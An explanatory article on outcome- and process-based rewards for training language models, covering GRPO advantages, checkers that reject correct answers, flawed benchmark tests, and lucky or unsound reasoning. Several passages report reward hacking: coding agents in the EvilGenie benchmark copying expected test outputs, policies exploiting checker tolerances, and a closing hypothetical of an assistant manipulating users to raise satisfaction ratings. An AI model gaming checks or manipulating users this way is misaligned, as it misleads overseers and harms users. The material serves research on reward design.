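# Process-based and outcome-based rewards for training models on tasks with many valid solution paths

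## How rewards train a model, and what counts as outcome or process

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts at a task. A program or another model gives each attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers use this method mostly where a program can compute the reward, as it often can in mathematics and coding. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of the errors such programs make, Gupta and Joshi (2026) describe reinforcement learning as the basis of most open reasoning models.

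An outcome reward depends only on the end result of an attempt, while a process reward depends on the steps taken to reach it, such as lines of reasoning or uses of a software tool. The difference matters a good deal on tasks with many valid solutions, because a correct result can look nothing like the reference answer, and a matching result can rest on bad reasoning. It may hardly matter on a task with one answer and one obvious method.

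### The training loop

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every possible next token a probability. The policy is the model viewed as a rule for assigning these probabilities. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task, including the reasoning, the final answer and any tool calls (requests to an outside program, such as a calculator).

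Take a small puzzle: make 24 from the numbers 2, 3, 4 and 6, using each exactly once, with ordinary arithmetic. Han, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models*, train models on puzzles of this type, under the name Game24, as one of four tasks whose solutions a program can verify. One round of training goes like this:

1. The trainer gives the policy the same puzzle several times. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ.
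2. A reward function turns each rollout into a number, say 1 for a correct solution and 0 for anything else.
3. An optimizer adjusts the model's weights slightly, so that the tokens of the better rollouts become more probable and those of the worse ones less probable.
4. The trainer moves on to other puzzles with the altered policy, and the small adjustments add up.

Reward-based training never shows the policy a solution, unlike supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, which raises the probability of demonstrated text. Verma (2026), in the practitioner's book *What Broke & Why*, points out that a policy learning from its own attempts can therefore stumble on a strategy that no demonstration contains, but if it never produces an attempt worth rewarding, there is nothing to reinforce. The optimizer also has access only to the rewards, not to what the designers wanted, so the policy drifts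 toward whatever earns reward.

How far should one rollout move the weights? Bista (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a textbook, starts from the simplest rule, REINFORCE:

update = (R − b) × Σₜ ∇ log π(token t | task, earlier tokens)

The sum on the right is the direction in which to change the weights to make this rollout more probable. R is the rollout's reward, and b is a baseline, roughly the expected reward. The update makes a rollout more probable if its reward is above the baseline and less probable if it is below. Without a baseline, a reward of 0.7 means very little, since it could be a good result on a hard task or a poor result on an easy one.

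### GRPO: the group as baseline

An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), gets its baseline from a second network that learns to predict rewards. That network is typically about as large as the policy itself, which makes it expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, group relative policy optimization or GRPO: sample a group of rollouts on the same task and use their average reward as the baseline. If G rollouts earn rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

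Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of r₁ … r_G) ÷ (standard deviation of r₁ … r_G)

Suppose four rollouts on the puzzle end in these expressions:

| Final expression | Value | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6×4×(3−2) | 24 | 1 | +1 |
| 6×3+4+2 | 24 | 1 | +1 |
| 6+4+3+2 | 15 | 0 | −1 |
| 6×4+3−2 | 25 | 0 | −1 |

The mean reward is 0.5. Every reward is 0.5 away from the mean, so the standard deviation is also 0.5 and the advantages are plus or minus 1. (Software that uses the sample standard deviation, which replaces G with G − 1, would give ±0.87. For a fixed group size, this changes only the scale.) Every token in a rollout then receives that rollout's advantage, whether the token is useful or filler.

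In *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, Bay and Yearick (2026) derive general formulas for right-or-wrong rewards. If k of the G rollouts are correct, the standard deviation of the rewards is √(k(G−k)) ÷ G, so each correct rollout has an advantage of √((G−k)/k) and each wrong one −√(k/(G−k)). A lone success among four rollouts therefore gets +1.73, a larger advantage than either success in the table. Bay and Yearick also prove that the standard deviation is exactly the factor that scales the contrast between the group's right and wrong rollouts in the weight update. For a given contrast, an even split therefore produces the largest update. If all the rollouts succeed or all of them fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that task.

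Rewards need not be 0 or 1. In an example from Bista, four rollouts earn 1, 0, 0.5 and 1. The rollout that earns 0.5 is below the mean of 0.625, so it gets an advantage of about −0.30 and becomes less probable. In a group with a mean below 0.5, the same rollout would have had a positive advantage.

GRPO has two safeguards against changing the model too much. It uses clipping, taken from PPO, to remove the incentive to move a token's probability far from its old value based on one batch. It also adds a penalty for drifting far from a reference copy of the model. The reward function alone still determines what counts as a good rollout.

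### What the reward function looks at

The most common outcome reward is final-answer matching, which compares the last answer in the rollout with one stored reference answer. The alternative is a checker, a program or model that decides whether a solution meets the task's requirements, whether or not it resembles a reference. Much of the literature calls both "verifiers", so readers can't tell from the term which one is meant.

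*Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) describes a task as a set of valid solutions, which may be empty or have one or more members. A reference answer is one member of that set. An ideal checker returns 1 for every member and 0 for everything else. When the set has exactly one member, and there is only one way to write it, matching an output against the reference answer gives the same result as checking it.

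A complete checker for the puzzle is easy to write, since it only has to confirm that the expression uses each number once and equals 24. Real checkers often fall short of this ideal. A computer program, for example, is usually tested on only a handful of inputs. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) calls such signals one-sided because a failed test is good evidence that the solution is wrong, while a pass means only that the tests found no fault.

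A reward function can make two kinds of error. A false rejection (false negative) marks a correct solution as wrong. A false acceptance (false positive) marks as correct either a wrong solution or a right answer reached through invalid reasoning. Gupta and Joshi caution that accepting a right answer with invalid reasoning is an error only if the designer meant to reward valid reasoning. For example, a rollout might write 6×3 = 17, then 4+2 = 7, then 17+7 = 24, and submit 6×3+4+2. The two mistakes cancel, and the submitted expression is correct. Rewarding this rollout is an error if the designer wants a model that can do arithmetic, but not if the designer only wants solved puzzles.

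### Many answers, many routes

"Many valid solutions" can mean two different things, and they cause trouble for different rewards.

A task can have many correct final answers. In the puzzle, 6×4×(3−2) and 6×3+4+2 are both correct, but they are different expressions, and reformatting can't turn one into the other. Gupta and Joshi's example of "1/2" and "0.5" is different because these are one answer in two notations, so a better comparison program can match them.

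A task can have one correct answer but many correct routes to it. For example, the answer to a school word problem may be 14, but one pupil sets up an equation and another works backwards from the total. Final-answer matching accepts both solutions because it checks only the answer. If the reward instead compares the steps with a stored model solution that uses the equation, it will reject the second pupil's solution even though it is correct.

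In some tasks the answer is itself a path, and the task's requirements determine how many paths are valid. In a maze task from *Learning to Correct* (2026), the policy submits a string of moves, and the checker simulates them and rewards any path that reaches the goal without crossing a wall or leaving the grid. In another task from the same paper, which involves finding a path through a network of states, the path must also be as short as possible.

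Suppose the stored reference for the puzzle is 6×4×(3−2). Final-answer matching accepts that expression and rejects both 6×3+4+2 and 6+4+3+2. A checker accepts the two expressions that equal 24 and rejects the one that equals 15. A step grade applies to the working as well as the final expression. It approves 6×3 = 18, 18+4 = 22, 22+2 = 24, but it may also approve 6+4 = 10, 10+3 = 13, 13+2 = 15, because the arithmetic is correct. An executability check tests only whether something runs without error, so it accepts all three expressions and would reject only something like 3÷(6−4−2), which divides by zero.

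These verdicts determine the advantages. If matching replaces the checker for the four rollouts in the table, the rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 0. The reference expression gets an advantage of +1.73, and the other three get −0.58 each. Training then pushes the policy away from 6×3+4+2, a correct solution, as strongly as from 15.

### Two meanings of "process"

How that faultless route to 15 should be graded depends on what a step grade is meant to measure, and researchers use "process-based" in two senses.

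In one sense of process-based reward, a grader judges each step by whether it is correct and makes sense given the earlier steps. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, asked people to label steps this way. They used "positive" for correct and reasonable steps, "negative" for incorrect or unreasonable ones, and "neutral" for ambiguous cases, including poor suggestions that are technically valid.

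In the other sense, a step is good if it tends to lead to success. In *Math-Shepherd*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) define a step's quality as "its potential to deduce the correct answer". They estimate it by having a model finish the solution several times from that point and counting how often the answer is correct, so nobody has to read the step.

The route to 15 shows how the two senses differ. After 6+4 = 10, the numbers 10, 3 and 2 remain, and 24 is still reachable, since (10−2)×3 = 24. After 10+3 = 13, only 13 and 2 remain, and no operation on them gives 24. The second step is correct arithmetic but makes success impossible, so a grader who judges arithmetic passes it, while one who judges whether 24 is still reachable fails it.

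Some definitions mix process and outcome. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked annotators to find the first "major mistake" in a solution, meaning a step that is incorrect or that has to be undone to reach the right answer. A true step such as 10+3 = 13 is therefore a major mistake if the solver can't reach the right answer without undoing it.

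A process reward model is a trained model that scores each step of a solution. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) notes that papers use the label both for models that judge whether the current step is correct and for models that predict whether the final answer will be right. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) would reserve the label for the first kind and call the second kind "value models". Uesato and colleagues trained a model of the second kind but called it an *outcome*-supervised reward model, while *Math-Shepherd* presents nearly the same quantity as a process reward. Readers therefore need to check how the training labels were produced to know what a "process reward" measures.

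The choice of sense changes what the policy learns. *DeepSeekMath* includes a version of GRPO for step grades. It pools all the grades in the group, normalizes each one by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and gives each token the sum of the normalized grades from its own step onward. The example here applies this method to two rollouts, the three-step route to 24 through 6×3 = 18 and the three-step route to 15.

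When steps are graded on their prospects, the first route earns 1, 1, 1 and the second 1, 0, 0. The mean is 0.67 and the standard deviation 0.47, so a grade of 1 normalizes to +0.71 and a grade of 0 to −1.41. The steps of the route to 24 then receive advantages of +2.12, +1.41 and +0.71, and those of the route to 15 receive −2.12, −2.83 and −1.41. The losing move, 10+3 = 13, receives the largest penalty. The step before it, 6+4 = 10, is harmless but is also penalized, because its advantage includes the normalized grades of the steps that follow.

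All six steps earn 1 if they are graded only on arithmetic. Because the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and training does not push the policy toward 24 rather than 15.

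## Final-answer matching when several answers are correct

Training repeats a false rejection, like that of 6×3+4+2 in the puzzle, every time the task comes up. The harm therefore depends on the average effect on the policy, since a single rejection would do little.

### How one stored answer bends the update

Suppose a policy reaches one correct answer by route A with probability 0.3, reaches a different correct answer by route B with probability 0.3, and gets the task wrong the remaining 40% of the time. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyze training by sorting rollouts into a few recurring types like these and following the probability of each type. In the simplest version of the calculation, which leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the average push on each type is

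push = probability of the type × (its reward − mean reward)

The probability appears because a type that the policy samples often contributes often to the update. If the reward accepts only A, the mean reward is 0.3, and the pushes are

- A: 0.3 × (1 − 0.3) = +0.21
- B: 0.3 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.09
- wrong answers: 0.4 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.12

A correct checker accepts both routes, so the mean reward is 0.6. A and B each get 0.3 × (1 − 0.6) = +0.12, and wrong answers get 0.4 × (0 − 0.6) = −0.24.

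Using a single reference answer therefore reverses the sign of B's advantage and halves the penalty for wrong answers. Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, hardly changes the comparison, because the two standard deviations are nearly equal (0.46 and 0.49).

The policy in this example still improves, since A is correct and becomes more common. The result is worse when the policy rarely produces the stored answer. Let A have probability 0.05 and B 0.55, with wrong answers still at 0.4. Matching against A gives pushes of about +0.048 for A, −0.028 for B and −0.020 for wrong answers. B gets a larger downward push than the wrong answers because the policy produces it more often. The probabilities must sum to one, and B loses so much that wrong answers become slightly more likely after the update. In a group of eight rollouts, there is also a 0.95⁸, or about 66%, chance that none takes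 route A. Every reward is then zero and the policy learns nothing, although more than half of its rollouts are correct on average.

A sound checker does not guarantee variety either. The push is proportional to the probability, so if A starts at 0.4 and B at 0.2, a checker that accepts both gives them +0.16 and +0.08. Rad and colleagues prove that in their simplified model the correct route with the highest initial probability eventually crowds out the rest. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) reports the same pattern in real models, which kept regenerating one dominant answer after ordinary training for a single answer. Models trained to put several answers into one response recovered more of the reference diagnoses on medical cases and a wider range of correct programs on coding problems. Some narrowing therefore comes from the training method. Which correct route survives depends on the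 policy's initial probabilities under a sound checker, and on the choice of reference answer under matching.

### Random errors and errors tied to one route

Two rates are often used to summarize a faulty reward. Let *a* be the false-acceptance rate (the share of wrong rollouts that the reward accepts), *b* the false-rejection rate (the share of correct rollouts that it rejects) and *p* the policy's true success rate. Correct rollouts earn 1 − b on average and wrong ones earn a, so

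expected reward = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − b)p

The first a is a constant, so the group baseline subtracts it. The remaining factor, 1 − a − b, is the difference in average reward between a correct rollout and a wrong one. Statisticians call it Youden's index, or J. Gupta and Joshi collect measured error rates for MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J was about 0.90. A language model acting as the checker rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, so its J was about 0.50.

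Rad and colleagues find that when J is positive, their model policy reaches the same result as it would with perfect rewards, only more slowly. When J is zero the policy drifts, and when J is negative it learns to give wrong answers. Their experiments on Python programming, with artificial noise, showed the same turning point. Real policies can learn despite a lot of this kind of noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment by Lv and colleagues in which a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards flipped on 40% of questions, compared with 75.9% without flips. However, tolerance varies between models. A Llama model in the same experiment collapsed at 30% flips, where J is still 0.4.

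All of this assumes that every correct rollout runs the same risk of rejection. In the example with A and B at 0.3 each, a reference that recognizes only A rejects half of all correct rollouts, so b = 0.5. A checker that rejects half of the correct rollouts at random has exactly the same b, the same J and the same mean reward:

| Reward | Push on A | Push on B | Push on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
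| Sound checker | +0.12 | +0.12 | −0.24 |
| Rejects half of correct rollouts at random | +0.06 | +0.06 | −0.12 |
| Accepts only A | +0.21 | −0.09 | −0.12 |

Random rejection multiplies every policy update by J, here 0.5, without changing its direction. When rejection is tied to B, the policy moves away from B. A designer who knows only the error rate can't tell which is happening.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested errors of both kinds in controlled training runs. The task was adding and subtracting decimals, as in 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. A program can always compute the right answer to such problems, so the experimenters could add any fault they chose to the checker. In one run, the checker rejected correct answers that used a common notation for displayed formulas. The models first stopped using the notation, then learned the arithmetic,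 and finished about as well as models trained with a checker that had no added faults. In another run, the checker rejected correct answers in English, and Gupta and Joshi note that the model avoided this by answering in Chinese.

Those results are fairly reassuring about accuracy but less so about variety, since in both cases the policy gave up a valid way of answering. It could do so without losing much accuracy because another way was easy to find, which may not be true when the rejected approach is a solution method rather than a style of notation. Gupta and Joshi also report that training leveled off below its normal result when false rejections covered a whole domain of questions.

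### How often answer checkers reject correct work

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three popular rule-based checkers on answers from four mathematics datasets. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct, and its judgments agreed closely with people's on 1,000 examples. More than 99% of the answers the checkers accepted were correct, but they accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest dataset. On general science questions, they accepted less than 60%. One cause was a difference in units, such as "180 minutes" for "3 hours". The checkers also missed more correct answers from stronger models, which can solve problems with more complicated answers, so these errors could become more common as training improves a model.

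Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, looked at about 226,000 responses that a widely used checker had marked wrong, and found that 38.5% of them were correct. This is a share of the rejected responses, although the abstract presents it as a share of all model responses. If a policy gets 80 of 100 problems right, and the checker rejects all 20 wrong answers and a tenth of the correct ones, then 8 of the 28 rejections (29%) are mistakes, even though b is only 10%. At a fixed b, this share grows as the policy improves.

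In Xu and colleagues' own GRPO runs on 5,000 difficult problems, an average of about 20% of rollouts at each step were false rejections. By the end of training, roughly half of the problems had produced at least one false rejection. Early on, the checker found no correct rollout for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% for language-model judges. The 15-point difference represents problems that the policy had solved at least once but learned nothing from.

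Many false rejections of correct answers are trivial to fix. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) rewrote nearly 5,000 reference answers in ways that cannot change their mathematical meaning and tested them on four checkers. Any rejection was therefore an error, and no human judge was needed. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2%. In one configuration, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and adding a full stop to an accepted expression could cause it to be rejected. Two configurations of the same software library disagreed on half of the cases. Xin did not train any models, and real policies won't produce these rewrites at equal rates, so the percentages don't measure how often rewards would be wrong in an actual training run.

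Exact matching can also reject numbers from software that are close enough for most purposes. In *One Policy Is Enough*, Dariani, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained models to use chemistry software and tried a reward that searched the final answer for each stored value, digit for digit. Only 57% of the numeric values matched exactly, while 92% were within 1%, so about a third were close enough but received no credit. Full credit required every value to match. If a question needs three values and the matches are independent, all three match exactly 19% of the time, compared with 78% with a 1% tolerance. Dariani and colleagues concluded that this reward added noise to training, and the run that included it was their least stable.

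The reference answers could also go out of date, because some of the chemistry tools query live databases whose contents change. A model could call the right tool, report its output exactly and still fail the comparison. Dariani and colleagues removed 57 of 1,623 training questions because the stored results could no longer be reproduced.

Nearly all of these measurements involve one answer written in two notations, or one number given at two precisions. They probably understate the problem for tasks whose correct answers differ in substance.

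### When tests encode one solution

Programming tasks can have the same problem, even though the reward usually depends on passing tests, which many different programs can do, rather than on matching a stored program. The tests often come from the same source as the reference solution and can carry over its incidental choices.

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 tasks in which a model must fix a reported problem in an open-source Python project. Each task comes from a real repair, and hidden tests, including those that accompanied the repair, determine whether the model's fix is correct. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks, or 27.6% of the benchmark. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had flawed tests that reject correct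 solutions.

OpenAI divides the flaws into two main groups. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow because they required particular implementation details. In pylint-4551, for example, the task was to make a diagram tool take account of Python type hints. The original programmer's solution happened to include a new function named `get_annotation`, which the problem report never mentions, and the tests import that function by name. A model that solves the problem without a function of that name fails with an import error before the tests check any behavior.

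In another 18.8%, the tests were too broad and checked for things the task description left out. The original fix for sympy-18199 corrected three bugs in a function that finds roots in modular arithmetic. The task describes only one, a missing root at zero, but the tests cover all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the described bug and failed on the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because its o3 model had not solved them consistently in 64 attempts. Impossible tasks will naturally be more common in such a group. The audit found about 82 flawed tasks, or about 16% of the full 500, but the true share could be higher because the audit did not cover the other 362.

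OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too, in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. A closer review by AI agents and a researcher confirmed 200 of those as broken (27.4% of all public tasks), and a separate review by engineers put the number at 249 (34.1%). OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Not all of the broken tasks reject correct solutions. Besides overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading descriptions, the audit counted tests so thin that incomplete solutions pass.

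Both audits concern benchmarks, which measure finished models. Tests taken from code repositories also serve as training rewards, where a flaw changes the model as well as its score. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of one such training collection, R2E-Gym, that found the opposite error, false acceptance. On at least a quarter of the tasks, an automated attacker found patches that were known to be incorrect but still passed the tests. Nobody seems to have measured how narrow tests affect a policy during training. Gupta and Joshi found no training studies on errors in checking long, tool-using tasks of this sort, so the effect has to be inferred from simpler settings.

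Narrow tests are likely to reward familiarity with the reference. OpenAI noticed that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that its engineers considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's reasoning shows that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. A training reward built on those tests would reinforce that recall and penalize a sound solution from a model that did not recall the parameter.

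*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), a benchmark for catching coding agents that cheat on tests, contains a stranger case. One programming problem gives a number N and asks for any pair of positive integers (A, M) such that N is the smallest n for which Aⁿ − 1 is a multiple of M. For N = 1, every pair of the form (A, 1) is correct, but the test harness accepts only (20250126, 1), which a solver can't work out from the problem.

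The agents could look up most of the benchmark's expected outputs, and some did. Nine of the 154 problems were ambiguous in this way or had faulty tests. OpenAI's coding agent Codex copied expected outputs into its program on four of the nine, Anthropic's Claude Code on three and Google's Gemini CLI on two. On the other 145 problems, Codex did so on one, Claude Code on three and Gemini CLI on none. Nine problems is a very small sample, and Gabor and colleagues tested existing agents rather than training one. Still, if this harness supplied the reward, copying the expected output on these nine problems would earn full marks and an honest program would earn nothing.

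A synthetic task can end up with a single reference answer that nobody chose. In *X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the reward is the fraction of tests that a program passes. The problems are machine-made and have no official outputs, so Wu and colleagues run several candidate solutions on each input and store the most common result. This works well when there is one right output, but if there are many, the candidates' outputs will scatter and the stored one will only be the most common. Wu and colleagues also discard the roughly 37% of tasks on which GPT-5 passes no tests, on the assumption that most are ambiguous or badly specified. This filter probably catches the worst cases, but only by removing many-answer tasks from training altogether. Their removal may matter, because Xu and colleagues found that models trained on questions with easily checked answers did poorly on questions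 whose answers are hard to check.

### Repairs, and where they stop working

The obvious fix for numerical answers is to allow a tolerance. A 1% margin would have accepted most of the rejected values in the chemistry study. But a margin that suits a measured quantity can make no sense for a count. One of the checkers in Xin's audit accepted any number within one part in 10,000 of the reference. It therefore rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted all of them from 10,000 upward, because 10,001 differs from 10,000 by only 0.01%. This change at 10,000 can't be seen in an average error rate.

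A policy can also learn to give wrong answers that fall within the checker's margin. In one of their runs, Egashira and colleagues had the checker accept wrong sums close enough to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the models gave. Almost all rollouts then earned the same reward, and learning stalled below the accuracy of clean training.

Equivalence rules go further than tolerances by stripping out spaces and stray punctuation, converting fractions to decimals, or using algebra software to test whether two expressions are equal. Xin's results suggest that the simplest rules would remove most of the failures in some checkers. It is harder to make algebraic comparison handle every input. The checker that used it never rejected a correct answer when it reached a verdict, but it crashed or timed out on 12.7% of inputs, often because it could not parse an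 unreduced fraction or a set.

Another option is to have a language model recheck the answers that the rules reject. When Huang and colleagues tried this in training, average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 55.0% to 57.3%, and training took about a quarter longer. The gain was larger, 3.6 points, on general science, where the rules alone had missed more than half of the correct answers. However, the policy can learn to produce wrong answers that the second checker accepts, as happened when Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model specifically for the job.

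Equivalence is also the wrong test for many tasks. In the 24 puzzle, algebra software would correctly accept 6×3+4+2 because it equals the stored answer, 6×4×(3−2). But it would also accept 6×4, which leaves out two of the numbers, and 12+12, which uses none of them. In the EvilGenie problem, an equivalence test would reject a valid answer, since (7, 1) is correct for N = 1 but no rule of algebra makes it equal to the reference answer, (20250126, 1).

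The remaining option is to store more references. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026) does this for science problems with images, comparing a model's reasoning with several worked solutions and counting the best match. The extra references matter because the same reasoning could score very differently against different worked solutions to one problem. But they help only if a solution resembles one of them. Where the correct answers form a short, known list, as with the plausible diagnoses for a patient, a set of references may be enough. The EvilGenie problem has at least 10¹⁸ valid pairs for N = 1, which is too many to list.

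A less obvious problem with an incomplete list is that extending it makes training discourage the remaining omitted routes more strongly. Suppose three correct routes have probabilities 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the reward accepts only the first. The mean reward is 0.3, and the update to the third route is 0.1 × (0 − 0.3) = −0.03. Adding the second route to the list is better overall, but it raises the mean to 0.5 and changes the third route's update to −0.05.

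An alternative to changing the reference is to correct the update mathematically. If errors are random, dividing the rewards by J restores the pushes to their proper size. But in the example where the reward accepts only A, this just doubles them, to +0.42 for A and −0.18 for B. Gupta and Joshi describe a different correction, which estimates the false-rejection rate during training by sending a tenth of the rejections to a small model. It raised a score from 20.4 to 31.2 with artificial rejections tied to format, but the gain with real checkers was only 1.2 to 2.8 points.

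When correct answers really differ, a more direct fix is to check each answer against the task's requirements instead of comparing it with a reference answer. For example, a false mathematical statement may have many counterexamples, and each can be tested. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), a language model writes a separate checking program for each statement. One author, a specialist, then independently judged 177 of the policy's answers. The programs had been right about 99 of the 101 answers they accepted and 74 of the 76 they rejected. Under 3% of these rejections were false, compared with 38.5% of those Xu and colleagues examined, although the two tasks are too different for a strict comparison.

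Requirements are harder to write as a program when the task is to repair software. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) have an AI agent study the project as it was before the repair and write a weighted list of things that any correct solution must do. A second model then marks each proposed repair against the list. Neither model sees the original repair, though its length determines roughly how long the list should be. Given one repair that passed the official tests and one that failed them on the same task, the score ranked the passing one higher about 83% of the time. Some of the disagreements between the scores and the tests came from tests that did not fit the task. Gerek and colleagues used the scores for evaluation, not training. Among repairs that passed the tests, those resembling the original still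 scored higher, so the method is not entirely independent of the original repair.

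## Correct answers reached by faulty reasoning

A checker that recognizes every correct answer prevents false rejections, but an outcome reward based on it can still accept unsound reasoning, because a lucky guess or a remembered answer receives the same reward as a careful derivation.

A model can also reach a correct answer through mistakes that cancel out. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which each round of a process reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up by 2 and reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the task is to find where it started. The model undid the individual moves correctly but counted each one as a whole round, so it undid six moves, or two rounds, instead of six rounds. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two rounds return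 the point to where it was. The same method would give a wrong answer for most other processes.

### What training does with a lucky answer

GRPO makes a lucky rollout more probable along with a sound one. But unsound reasoning usually fails, which gives an outcome reward some power to favor sound reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, work out how much. Let α be the probability that sound reasoning ends in the correct answer, β the same probability for unsound reasoning, and q the share of rollouts with sound reasoning. In a large group, the average advantages are

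- sound reasoning: (1 − q)(α − β) ÷ σ
- unsound reasoning: −q(α − β) ÷ σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. As long as α is larger than β, training makes sound reasoning more common, although the reward function never looks at it.

Guessable answers weaken this effect by raising β. Suppose that 40% of rollouts are sound and that α is 0.9. If unsound reasoning succeeds 5% of the time, α − β is 0.85 and about 8% of the rewarded rollouts are lucky. If unsound reasoning amounts to a blind guess among four options, it succeeds 25% of the time, so α − β falls to 0.65 and the lucky share rises to 29%. On a yes-or-no question, α − β is 0.4 and the lucky share is 45%. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only multiple-choice questions, warns that such a model can reach the correct option through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

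Answers can be guessed even when questions are not multiple-choice. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) looked for shortcuts such as guessing or numerical search in solutions to hard science problems. They found shortcuts in 16% of solutions on one physics benchmark and 42% on a set of mathematics questions, although the physics benchmark was among the hardest. They suggest, but do not claim to have shown, that whole numbers and names are easier to guess and check than formulas.

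Wen and colleagues' theorem also concerns unsound reasoning on average, so one reliable shortcut can do well even if other unsound reasoning does badly. Suppose a policy attempts a genuine derivation in 30% of its rollouts and gets it right half the time. Another 10% jump to a remembered answer, which is always right, and the remaining 60% use muddled reasoning and are always wrong. The success rate is 0.5 for derivations (α) and about 0.14 for the other rollouts combined (β), so the theorem's condition holds. The mean reward is 0.25, so before division by the standard deviation, the average advantage is 0.25 for derivations and 0.75 for remembered answers. The shortcut's probability therefore initially grows three times as fast, relative to its starting value. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that the condition can fail when a model starts with a bad habit that happens to produce right answers.

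Their own training run gives some support to both sides. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with an outcome reward and had another model judge its reasoning. The share of correct answers that were backed by sound reasoning rose steadily. But after 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, and a substantial fraction of those responses still contained flawed reasoning. When all the responses sampled for a question are correct, an outcome reward provides little signal for further improvement.

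The rewards alone don't reveal how serious the problem is. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a trainer observes during reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) is generally not enough to detect the errors a checker accepts. The paper's remedy needs outside information from audits that establish whether some of the responses are really correct.

### An early comparison on school mathematics

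In 2022, Uesato and colleagues ran the first comprehensive comparison of outcome and process supervision on a language task. They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a collection of school word problems with whole-number answers and human-written solutions. In each of several rounds, the outcome-based version wrote 96 solutions to each problem and trained on those that ended in the right number. The process-based version learned by imitating the human-written solutions, without a reward for each step. At test time, each model solved each problem 96 times and gave its most common answer.

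A model trained with outcome supervision and one trained with process supervision got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Annotators then checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct answers from each model. They found at least one mistake in 19.8% of the outcome-supervised model's solutions and 11.4% of the process-supervised model's. One problem asked how many face masks a man uses every two days if he uses six a day. The outcome-supervised model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and got the right answer, 12.

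The best method in the study reduced final-answer errors from the previous best of 16.8% to 12.7%, and reasoning errors among correct answers from 14.0% to 3.4%. However, the 14.0% came from a different, much larger model that had only been shown a few examples in its prompt, so the drop to 3.4% can't be attributed to process supervision alone. The estimates are also noisy. The 3.4% becomes 0% if both annotators have to agree on an error and 6.8% if one is enough.

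The best method took a model trained to imitate human solutions and trained it further on solutions chosen by an outcome-trained reward model, without human labels for individual steps. The reward model predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right. In its training data, every step of a solution got the same label, based on whether the final answer was right. Yet its predictions agreed with human judgments of the steps 85% of the time and with labels based on the final answer only 77% of the time.

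Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier for a model than working out the answer internally. In mathematics, a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model that learns to spot wrong steps can predict failure fairly well. This accidental step grading was useful. Reasoning errors in the outcome-based version fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the reward model, instead of the answer check, chose the solutions to train on. (Both figures also include using a reward model to pick the final solution.)

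The effect may be weaker outside mathematics, where a bad step can improve the measured result. For example, an assistant that manipulates its users may get them to report more satisfaction. A reward model trained to predict those reports could then learn to score manipulation highly.

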